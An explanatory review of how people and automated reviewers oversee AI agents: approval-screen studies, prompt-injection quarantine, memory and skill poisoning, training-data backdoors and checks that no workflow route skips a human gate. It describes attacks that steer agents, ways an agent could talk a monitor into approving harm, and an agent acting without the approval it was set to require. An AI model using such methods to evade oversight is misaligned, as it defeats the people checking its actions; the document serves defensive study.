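Endorsement also provided only a small part of the protection, because blacking out untrusted text had already stopped most attacks. In a version without the endorsement tools and policy checks, where the planner could read the quarantined model's answers directly, attacks succeeded in only 1.5% of the harmful-step tasks and 3.8% of the false-value tasks. Endorsement helped mainly by letting the agent use some of what it found on the screen without asking anyone.

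### Values that nothing can confirm

SA-CUA can't act on a value that appears only in untrusted content. In one website task, it must send $100 to Whole Foods Market using the correct account number. The number is only on the untrusted page, so SA-CUA can't check it against another source, and the task fails. The unprotected agent completes the payment because it uses the number on the page without checking it. A similar problem arises in shopping when the user wants a laptop that meets some condition and the only evidence is in the seller's description.

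Long email tasks were difficult too. With GPT-5.6 Luna, SA-CUA completed 36% of the tasks in the Thunderbird email program. It often failed because the agent couldn't endorse a value it needed or find the right message on a mostly black screen.

The guarantee is also limited to whether outsiders can steer the agent. SA-CUA could still disclose private data, for example in a public Reddit post. In the invoice task, it could check the auditor's address against the contact list but would not check whether report.csv contained totals or raw rows.

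A person could decide the cases that the software can't. But if they saw only the same untrusted page before approving a payment, they couldn't tell whether the account number was right either. They would need to look it up in a source the attacker couldn't have changed, such as the company's vendor records. They could then approve that one payment without approving the rest of the page.

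## What does a reviewer need to see of the earlier steps?

Looking up an account number only helps if the reviewer realises it needs checking, and on an approval screen it looks like any other number. A file called report.csv looks like the one the user asked for unless the screen shows how the agent made it. But a screen listing everything the agent did could run to dozens of entries, and many reviewers would not read them all.

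### Four screens for the same requests

The user study by Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, with 20 volunteers using each. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from workflows of up to 12 steps in email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

The two simplest screens showed either a short description of the action or the exact arguments of the call. A third screen added the user's restrictions and a chronological log of the earlier steps.

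The fourth screen showed the same facts as the log but organised them around the effect of the request. For report.csv, it quoted the user's instruction at the top and put the file's history beside the exact transfer the agent proposed. A sentence just above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the request would send it to the auditor. The screen highlighted the two events this sentence was based on, and the reviewer could open them. It left the reviewer to judge whether the request broke the restriction.

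| What the screen showed | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension accuracy | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, restrictions and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
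| Same facts, linked to the effect | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers with the fourth screen approved 37 fewer violations than those with the first, but only 7 fewer legitimate requests, so they were not just refusing more of everything. But they took about twice as long and rated the work as considerably more demanding. Even with all the evidence in front of them, they approved nearly a quarter of the violations.

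### More information or better organisation?

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Reviewers approved 27 fewer violations with the log screen than with the first screen. But the log screen added both the user's restrictions and the earlier steps, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

The last two screens contained identical facts, so any difference in results should come from how they were organised. Reviewers approved 10 fewer violations with the linked version. After adjusting for factors such as the participant and the scenario, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a nine in ten chance that the linked version helped, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The evidence that it saved time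 is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

How the record is organised is likely to matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the details of an agent's run are dense and long, appear quickly, and are scattered across components that may change or disappear. A reviewer with a log has to find the two entries that matter and connect them.

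Language models also have trouble with long records. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Models were given the record up to that point and asked to identify the decision that needed checking, with evidence. Three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of cases for the shortest third of the records, but only 42% for the longest third. Grouping the evidence by activity, with links to the original entries, raised the figure for the longest records to about 53%. However, models sometimes got better at finding the evidence while getting worse at understanding the decision.

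Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study had a related difficulty. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved it in 7 of 30 decisions with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked screen. Suppose the agent copied the raw rows into a spreadsheet, merged that into a second one, and exported the result as the attachment. A single sentence connecting the attachment to the raw rows leaves out both spreadsheets, so a reviewer may not understand or believe it. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram of the file's history or a step-by-step derivation, but they haven't tested either. Their 30 decisions per screen are also too few to rule out some benefit from the sentence.

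The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and they had nothing to lose by approving a bad request. Half the requests were malicious, which is far more than most reviewers would see. Suppose instead that 1 request in 100 is a violation, and that reviewers behave as they did in the study. Out of 10,000 requests, reviewers using the linked screen would approve about 24 violations, compared with 55 for those using the short description. But they would also refuse about 1,400 legitimate requests, compared with about 825. In practice, reviewers would probably become less suspicious after a long run of legitimate requests, so they might catch fewer violations and also refuse fewer legitimate requests.

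### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a similar idea. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, and each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. Participants judged whether an agent had completed a task correctly rather than approving an action in advance, but they too had to work from a record of the agent's steps.

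The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary display, which lists the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the record too long and repetitive to review comfortably.

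For the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a written explanation with links to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The checklist took the longest to review.

The third study tested a new display that combined the checklist with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report:

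| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display helped participants find errors faster, but they missed just as many as with the old one. Overall accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the old display.

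The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old display, participants who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new display. Being less sure might lead someone to check again or ask a colleague. However, the samples were very small, and the interval around the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have made accuracy more similar between the displays.

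In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the linked screen than with the log. The results may differ because the new Magentic-UI display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted based on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met therefore got a green check mark, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these check marks contributed to the false confidence. Hossain and colleagues' screen used a separate record of events and did not show whether requirements had been met.

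### Why a sensible process can mislead

Participants who accepted wrong answers in the second study often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." But sensible steps are weak evidence of a correct answer, because the agent can carry one of them out badly. For example, "Visit the aquarium's website, find the prices, calculate the saving" describes a good approach even if the agent made up one of the prices.

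Shorter summaries are more likely to hide this kind of error. For example, "read the invoices, prepare a report, send it to the auditor" describes both a run that sends totals and one that sends raw rows.

A record of what the agent did may also omit what it failed to do. One participant observed that people can check the path the agent took but not the sources it never consulted. If the agent overlooked a second folder of invoices, every entry in the log could be accurate and the total could still be wrong. Participants wanted displays to show what the agent had looked for and not found, and what it had assumed. A note such as "No youth price found; used an estimate" would be much more useful to a reviewer than another screenshot of a page the agent visited.

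Leaving out the process altogether doesn't work well either. Several participants found the checklist confusing without its context, and they went back to the full record eight times with the checklist and four times with the flowchart. It seems best to start with the result and the user's requirements and make the supporting steps easy to reach.

### How often people notice a compromised agent

The people in these studies knew that they were there to review something. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead studied people who were trying to get work done. Each of the 303 participants completed three tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV manipulated the agent's ranking of the candidates. Participants later answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual.

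Among people warned once at the start, 8.6% noticed something, and only 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. When a reminder appeared beside every response from the agent, 20.0% noticed something. When alerts interrupted the work and required an acknowledgement, 25.0% noticed something and 17.2% identified the attack.

Interrupting people therefore seems to help, though by how much is uncertain. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people but report noticing rates for groups of 183, 60 and 60. They also counted "unsure" as noticing. Every task contained an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often people raised false alarms. The alerts appeared only with suspicious output, which made them more reliable than most real ones would be.

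Alerts helped most when people could easily check the problem. They raised the share of people who noticed the problem from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 10% to 50% when it answered a question from web sources. When the agent compared travel options or handled email, the share rose only from 8% or 9% to 15%. Each figure with alerts probably comes from only about 20 people, but the pattern makes sense, since a warning is of little use to someone who would need half an hour to check it.

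Some participants checked only the beginning. One "only checked the first few things if they matched" and then trusted the rest. This is particularly risky when harm builds up over several steps. In the invoice task, the agent could open the right folder and read the right invoices before it reached the vendor's note, so the early steps would pass review.

Some people who missed the attack said the warnings made them trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

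### Four rules for an approval screen

Hossain and colleagues based their linked screen on four design rules: restate the user's limit, show the exact action, state the combined effect, and link each claim to a record. They tested the screen as a whole, so the study can't show how much each rule contributes. Other evidence supports some of the rules individually.

The screen should quote the user's limit word for word so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked for. In the invoice task, the agent is allowed to email the auditor, but the user asked it to send only totals. A screen that confirms only the permission omits the limit that the reviewer needs to check the email against.

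People often approve actions beyond the task even when they understand the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering messages and arranging a trip to the airport. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount. One group of 34 people had to decide on every action, and they approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the assigned task. Twelve of them let the agent read recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

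Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm the flight, and the people who approved the call may have welcomed the help. Yan classified actions by whether the task required them, which isn't always the same as whether the person minded. A quoted limit would make it clearer when an approval extends the task, but Yan didn't test whether it would change people's decisions.

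To show the exact action, the screen should take the tool, file and recipient from the software that records events, not from the agent's description. In a small example from the Magentic-UI studies, an agent was ordering pizza and its log showed that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two. If the arguments change after the reviewer has approved them, the gate has to check again.

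Stating the combined effect means the reviewer doesn't have to connect the earlier steps to the request. "Send report.csv" and "copied rows from the accounts database" may be 10 entries apart in a log, and the reviewer has to read them together to see why they matter. Hossain and colleagues leave the verdict to the reviewer mainly to keep the comparison with the log fair, but this may also help the reviewer judge independently. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also discusses this tendency, which is called anchoring bias.

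Linking each claim to a record makes it quicker to check, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal. Each link should lead to the evidence that settles the question, such as the step that wrote the rows to the file, rather than to the whole log. Where the record is incomplete, the screen should show a message such as "No record of how this file was made". This gives the reviewer a reason to open the file, which they may not do if they see a blank space and assume nothing is wrong.

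### When the summary is wrong

The main objection to a screen like this is that the summary could cause errors. If the monitor failed to record that the agent had copied the raw rows, the summary might describe report.csv as containing only totals. A reviewer who saw only the request might have opened the file, but one who had read the summary would have less reason to.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how such a mistake could spread. In the system it proposes, one agent links a code change to the problem it is meant to solve, and the programmer confirms the link. If the agent picks the wrong problem and the programmer accepts it without checking, later agents will write a misleading summary and may choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. The example is hypothetical, but any workflow where later steps depend on an early summary has the same weakness.

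Hossain and colleagues accept the objection. Their participants saw only correct statements, and they call for a study with deliberately wrong ones. Until somebody runs it, a rough calculation can show how accurate the summaries would need to be. Suppose reviewers approve 24.2% of violations when the summary is correct, as in the study, and all violations when the summary wrongly makes them look harmless. If the summary is wrong for a share *w* of violations, reviewers approve

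0.242(1 − *w*) + *w*

of them overall. This is better than the 32.5% for the plain log as long as *w* is below about 11%. The monitor missed 7 of 120 violations (6%) in its own tests, so the summary would still come out ahead, though not by much. Under adaptive attacks or with parts of the record missing, the monitor did worse.

The calculation is pessimistic because some reviewers would follow the links and discover the mistake. But the results from Magentic-UI suggest that links alone aren't a strong safeguard, since participants could click from every check mark to its evidence and still accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. The calculation also assumes that the log is right when the summary is wrong. If the recorder never captured the copying step, both screens would mislead the reviewer.

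### Reviewers that receive less on purpose

More evidence from the earlier steps generally seems to help a human reviewer, but some designers of automated reviewers deliberately give the reviewer less. This matters because software now makes many review decisions, sometimes without the user's knowledge. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents and found that they mostly offered either frequent prompts or automated review with little transparency. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, although the user had selected "Needs approval" for that tool.

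The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's commentary because the agent could use it to talk the classifier into a bad decision, such as by asserting that the user had "implicitly approved" an action or that the agent owned what it was about to delete. An agent that has misunderstood its task can also mislead a reviewer without meaning to, because it will usually describe its actions in a way that fits the misunderstanding.

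Anthropic leaves out tool results because they can contain an attacker's text. If the classifier read them, the vendor's note that led the agent to copy the raw rows might also lead the classifier to conclude that the auditor needed those rows.

Hossain and colleagues apply part of the same principle to human reviewers. Their screen also leaves out the agent's account of what it did, but it includes the events the recorder captured.

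The classifier can't reliably judge some actions from this restricted evidence. Suppose the agent proposes a payment to an account number that the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the number in the company's vendor records, found it in a poisoned note, or invented it. The tool call looks the same in all three cases. Blocking every such payment would also block the legitimate ones.

Files can cause a similar problem. If the agent types the raw rows into report.csv, they appear in the arguments of the call that writes the file. But if the agent runs a program that exports them from the database, the classifier receives only the command. The command might show that the file contains full rows, or it might just run a script with an uninformative name.

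A reviewer who sees only an agent's actions can also miss a harmful aim that shows only in its reasoning. Anthropic therefore regards its classifier as a complement to monitoring the agent's reasoning.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex receives more evidence, typically the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. This reviewer could find out where the account number came from. But it may also read text that an attacker wrote or the agent's justification of its own mistake. Anthropic's classifier did worse with this kind of material, but OpenAI's reviewer may not.

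### Giving a restricted reviewer trusted provenance

A reviewer might be able to answer some of these questions from provenance records, without reading the text itself. For the payment, the software that tracks data could add a line such as "account number: from an external document, untrusted; no match in vendor records". For report.csv, it could add "derived from: raw invoice rows". Each line would give the classifier the fact it was missing without including anything from the vendor's note.

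This works only if the attacker can't influence the record's contents. Software outside the agent's control would have to write it, using a fixed set of terms. The record should identify outside files by a number or a type, because even a name can be a problem: a vendor could call an attachment "approved-by-finance.pdf". It should also be short, covering only the data in the proposed call. Anthropic suspects that its classifier did better with less material partly because a shorter record is easier to read.

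The classifier would still need to decide what the user had agreed to, and it got this wrong in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. For instance, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, but doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history. A record of where the data came from can't show what the user meant, so a case like this should go back to the user.

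A provenance record also can't show whether the agent read its sources correctly. If the agent misread one invoice, the record would still trace the total to the right invoices, but the total would be wrong. Someone would have to check the figures against the invoices, and a link from the total to each amount would make that much quicker.

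## What if the harm is stored and acted on in a later session?

A reviewer can trace a total back to the invoices only if the record of that work still exists. Suppose that in March, after reading the vendor's note, the agent saves "the auditor wants full rows" to its memory. In June, a different employee asks it to send the quarterly report. The agent reads the saved line and attaches the raw rows. The March conversation is gone, and the June reviewer doesn't know about the note or the instruction to send only totals.

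Other things can outlast a session. The agent may leave a spreadsheet in a shared folder or change a skill, which is a reusable package of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. A document can also become a training example and change how a future model behaves.

A reviewer could step in at three points:

| Point of review | What the reviewer can know | How much there is to check | What the reviewer can still prevent |
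|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the item | Where the item came from, but not how anyone will use it | Each item once | Every later use |
| The agent reads it back | The new task, and the item's origin if somebody recorded it | Each item every time the agent retrieves it | Its use in this session, but not what earlier sessions did with it |
| The item leads to a consequential action | The exact effect, and the item's history if somebody recorded it | Only the actions | This action, though the item stays in storage |

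### Checking an item before the agent saves it

Rejecting the memory entry in March would take one decision and prevent every later use. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that once the entry is in storage, filtering the current prompt can't undo it. But a reviewer could miss a false entry in March, because it can look just like a true one.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory system that screens every item before storing it. Karunanidhi's own company makes the system. The screen caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one test set, but it refused none of 360 plainly worded false memories, such as a wrong count of the user's music playlists. These false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored items, yet the share of questions answered correctly from memory fell from 85% to 30%. To catch them, the screen would have needed the correct answers in advance.

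Some memory entries become harmful only later. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of poisoned memory. Without defences, the models did what the attacker wanted in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Checking entries as they were saved stopped many that were harmful by themselves. These checks were much less reliable when several harmless-looking entries misled the agent together, or when an entry had no effect until a particular task came up. To catch such entries when they are saved, a human reviewer would have to foresee the other entries or the later task.

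*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends narrow rules about what an agent may save. Such rules avoid some of this guesswork. For example, a company could let the invoice agent remember vendors' contact details but not statements about what a recipient is allowed to receive.

Software can record an item's origin when the item is saved, even if nobody can judge the item at that point. It has to do this then because the agent may later summarise a web page in its own words, and the summary looks like the agent's own note. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, therefore labels each item by the channel its text arrived through, and anything derived from that text inherits the label. *SMSR* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a fixed filter that judges only an item's text at retrieval can't guarantee protection against an attacker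 who adapts to it.

### Checking it when the agent reads it back

By June, a reviewer could compare the entry with the new task, but would have to repeat the check every time the agent retrieved the entry. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much work this repetition adds when nobody is attacking. The test used five long conversations and ran three times. A filter that judged each message once, when it was written to memory, made 2,250 decisions and could see the speaker's name and the full text. Applying a filter at retrieval instead took 7,650 decisions, because it judged the ten memories retrieved for each question. It could not see the question or the original message.

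None of the material was planted, so every alarm was false. The filter that ran when memories were written raised 9 alarms (0.4%). The filter that ran when they were read raised about 170 (2.2%) and withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason to withhold only two. Neither filter measurably reduced answer accuracy. The filters used different prompts as well as different evidence, so Bhowmik doesn't attribute the whole difference in alarms to timing.

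Software can also rank memories by origin instead of withholding them. Karunanidhi's system gives each memory a score:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust + other terms.

Memories from the user's own conversations get a trust score of 0.7, and those from untrusted outside material get 0. If the other terms are equal, an outside memory outranks one of the user's own when its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7*w*ₜ / *w*ₛ, where *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are the weights on trust and similarity. With the default weights, this threshold was 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the questions and had a lead of 0.32, so the ranking made almost no difference, and accuracy was 32%.

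Giving trust more weight raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But in another test, where there were no false memories and the genuine answers came from outside sources, accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because the agent no longer retrieved any of those answers. An invoice agent gets many of its facts from vendors, so a setting this strict could make it useless. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of outside material instead, but hasn't built or tested this.

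### Restoring the history before the agent acts

Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, studied files and database records that carry over from one session to another. In their setting, an attacker controls two third-party skills. While using one skill for ordinary work, the agent saves a file containing an unwanted instruction, data outside the later task's scope, or a false fact. In a new session with no memory of the earlier conversation, the other skill leads the agent to rely on that file.

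They ran 270 such cases on seven models, with nobody approving tool calls. The attack succeeded in 47% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In 53% of all runs, the agent achieved the attacker's aim and also finished the user's task, so a user who checked only that the work was done would have seen nothing wrong. The attack carried over from one session to the next most often when it used false facts (61% of runs), compared with 50% for instructions and 40% for out-of-scope data.

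Their defence, SkillRelayGuard, starts when the first session ends. A separate model identifies which skills influenced which files. For each link, it must cite a requirement in the skill, a record of the agent carrying it out, and the resulting change in the file. Ordinary software confirms that the cited evidence exists and stores the history where the agent can't edit it. The software also stores a fingerprint of the file's contents so that a later session can match the history to the right version.

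When a later session reads the file, the software adds the original task, the skills involved and the supporting evidence to the agent's context, along with a notice that requests inside the file don't extend what the user has authorised. In the invoice task, this could show the agent in the June session that the line about full rows came from a March reconciliation job, not from the auditor.

This warning arrives only after the tool call that reads the file has finished, so it comes too late if the same call also sends the file.

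SkillRelayGuard therefore also reviews certain operations before they run. Another model, the reviewer, receives the current task, the exact request and relevant original materials, preferably in versions saved before the workflow began. It advises the agent to proceed, revise or hold. If the agent changes the request, the reviewer checks it again. In one case, draft release notes repeated a false claim that no validation issues remained. After the reviewer advised holding them, the agent reread the original records and corrected the notes.

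Across three agents, attack success fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, while task completion rose from 79.6% to 87.5%, probably in part because correcting a false fact also improved the user's work. Liao and colleagues tested the two parts separately on one agent:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| History added at reading | 73.3% | 93.3% |
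| Review before the operation | 25.9% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

Telling the agent where a file came from helped little by itself. Review before the operation helped much more, but the reviewer also had the provenance records, so the test can't show how well review would have worked without them.

Every case contained an attack, so the study doesn't show how often the reviewer would hold up work that contained no attack. GPT-5.4 was both the reviewer and the judge of whether attacks had succeeded, so it could have missed the same problems in both roles. The defence used only 4.3% of the tokens but about 40% of the running time.

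The agent can ignore SkillRelayGuard's advice. Louck's system instead blocks any action that uses an important value, such as a payee, from untrusted memory, unless two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once and lapses if the value changes. In tests on eight models, no attacks succeeded against this system, while up to 68% of attacks that disguised an item's origin succeeded against existing defences. The result depends on correct labels, so a compromised tool that the system trusts could still cause harm.

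Blocking the action doesn't remove the stored item. If the June reviewer refuses to send the raw rows, the line about full rows will still be there in the next employee's session. The reviewer also needs a way to delete the line and find any files or notes the agent derived from it.

### Training data, where the delay is longest

A poisoned training example may take effect months later, in a model that many organisations use. Nobody can inspect the example when the model uses it, because training turns documents into numerical settings called parameters and leaves no separate entry to open or delete. Removing the example's influence may require retraining the model.

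In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents in the training text made models of every size produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared, but planting 100 did not. For the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

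Reviewing a sample is unlikely to find so few documents. Suppose 250 of 250 million documents are harmful and a team reads *n* at random. The chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

Reading a sample of 10,000 documents gives a 1% chance of including a harmful one. A 95% chance would take about 3 million documents, or roughly 25 years of full-time work at a minute each. Even then, the team would have to recognise the harmful document and find the others. If the collection doubled in size, a sample of the same size would be about half as likely to include one, while the attacker would still need only about 250 harmful documents.

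Automated filters can check everything, but they may have to be very accurate. If 100 planted documents are too few for an attack to work, a filter could stop the attack by removing 60% of the planted documents when there are 250, but it would have to remove 96% when there are 2,500.

Dataset provenance lets developers exclude a whole source they don't trust, or remove everything it supplied before training the next model. But a website's name may be too coarse a label. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that material posted in public comment sections could reach about 0.13% of the documents in a web-based training set, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one such set. A useful record would therefore distinguish an article from the comments below it.

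### What 250 documents do not show

Producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model was far smaller than leading ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

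In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned training data could later make an agent propose a harmful command. They poisoned the initial training data of small models, then used clean data to train them as agents that run commands. When planted documents made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, proposed the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts containing the more effective trigger, compared with 13% for the smallest model. With only 2,500 planted documents and a less effective trigger, the largest model's figure was 1.4%, based on a single training run. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

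Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They planted preferences for one company over another. After later training, about 40% of the effect remained in their smallest model but under 15% in the two largest. The two studies used different planted behaviours and training methods, and all the models were small, so neither result establishes what would happen in a frontier model.

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data in some attacks, but not in all. *SilentCall* (2026) poisoned the later training of a tool-using model and found that the number mattered more, though no attack reached the study's 90% success threshold with fewer than 750 examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a fondness for a country, religion or politician and found that the share mattered more. None of the 11 data checks they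 tried reliably removed it, including one by a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. A person could read every example in such a dataset and find nothing wrong. The researchers recommend combining provenance with audits of the whole dataset and of the trained model.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. But that check couldn't rely on where the current session's content came from. If the agent had read only the user's request, its context would count as trusted, and the trusted action policy would allow a harmful command learned in training. The reviewer would have to notice that nothing the user asked for required the command.

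## How can we check that no route avoids the gate?

Checking an agent's actions before they run protects only against the actions that reach the check. A developer may put a gate in front of the email to the auditor, then add a shortcut that bypasses it. If the developer has fixed the workflow's steps in advance, software can look for such shortcuts before the workflow runs.

### Removing the reviewers from the graph

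A graph can represent such a workflow. Each node is a step, such as reading a file, calling a language model or asking a person. An arrow from one node to another means that the second step can directly follow the first. The workflow has path coverage if every route from the start to a consequential action passes through a suitable gate.

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that can test for this. It reads workflows built with four common agent frameworks (software kits for building agents) and turns them into graphs that label each node's type, such as model, tool or human. The user lists the sensitive tools. The software then takes three steps:

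1. It deletes every human node, along with the arrows into and out of it.
2. It follows the remaining arrows from the start and marks every step it can reach.
3. It reports any sensitive tool it has marked.

If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, there is a route to that tool without human review. If it doesn't, every route to the tool passes through at least one of the deleted nodes. The search is fast because it examines each node and arrow only once.

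Suppose a developer builds the invoice task as a fixed workflow that reads the invoices, builds report.csv and checks the file's format. If the format is valid, a person reviews the file before the workflow sends it. If not, a repair step fixes the file, but the developer has connected that step directly to the sending step, so no one reviews the repaired file.

| Step | Where it leads | Can the search reach it without the review? |
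|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Build report | Yes |
| Build report | Check format | Yes |
| Check format | Human review if valid, repair file if not | Yes |
| Human review | Send | Deleted |
| Repair file | Send | Yes |
| Send | End | Yes, from the repair step |

The tool would report the route through the repair step. The developer could close that route by sending repaired files back to the format check. With the review deleted, the search would then go back and forth between the check and the repair step without reaching the send.

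Ordinary testing would reveal the shortcut only if a test happened to produce a badly formatted file. Xavier and colleagues generated ten random runs of each workflow in their collection. One workflow had a similar shortcut that could skip a required review after drafting an email. None of its ten runs took that route, but a search of the graph found it.

### One gate or several

In graph theory, node A *dominates* node B if every path from the start to B passes through A. In the corrected invoice workflow, the human review dominates the send step.

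Several gates can also cover an action together. Suppose a finance manager reviews ordinary reports, a privacy officer reviews reports that contain people's names, and both branches lead to the same send. Neither gate dominates the send, because each branch avoids one of them. But if the software deletes both gates, the search can't reach the send, so every route passes through at least one of them.

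Deleting every human node treats all human steps as equally good. If the workflow asks the user which month the report should cover, that question also counts as a human step, so a route through it would pass the test even if nobody reviewed the file. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore specifies which type of gate each route needs. For reports with names, only the privacy officer's review would count.

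### What older workflow checks leave out

Researchers checked business procedures in a similar way long before AI agents. In *Verification of Workflow Nets*, van der Aalst represented procedures as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as tasks run, and showed that standard techniques for analysing these nets could verify that a procedure was correct.

Researchers usually check a property called soundness. *Incentive Alignment of Business Processes* (2020) lists its three requirements: a case can finish from any point it reaches, no work remains open when it finishes, and every task can run in some case. In *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues explain that soundness rules out faults, such as a workflow getting stuck, that a checker can detect without knowledge of the subject.

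Deciding whether an email to an auditor needs approval takes knowledge of the subject. The faulty invoice workflow is sound in the technical sense, because it always finishes and every step can run. The software can find the shortcut only if somebody tells it that sending the email is sensitive.

### What Agentproof found in 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues ran Agentproof on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way forward or a loop with no exit. Ten had no human step. That count comes from a simpler test that looks for a human node anywhere in the graph, so it doesn't show how many workflows had a gate that some route avoided.

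Neither figure measures how common these problems are in practice. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. They accept that some of the ten workflows carried so little risk that they may not have needed human review. The n8n survey by Tang and colleagues is a better guide to real designs, but it counted a workflow as human-gated if any path had an approval step. The share with an approval step on every path may therefore be lower than the 2.78% it reported.

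The result also depends on whether the tool recognises human steps correctly. In workflows built with LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, Agentproof looks for "human" in a step's name. It would classify a step called "manager_approval" as a model step and could report a gap that doesn't exist. It might count "humanize_tone", a step that makes text sound friendlier, as a human step and miss a real gap. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's pause markers instead.

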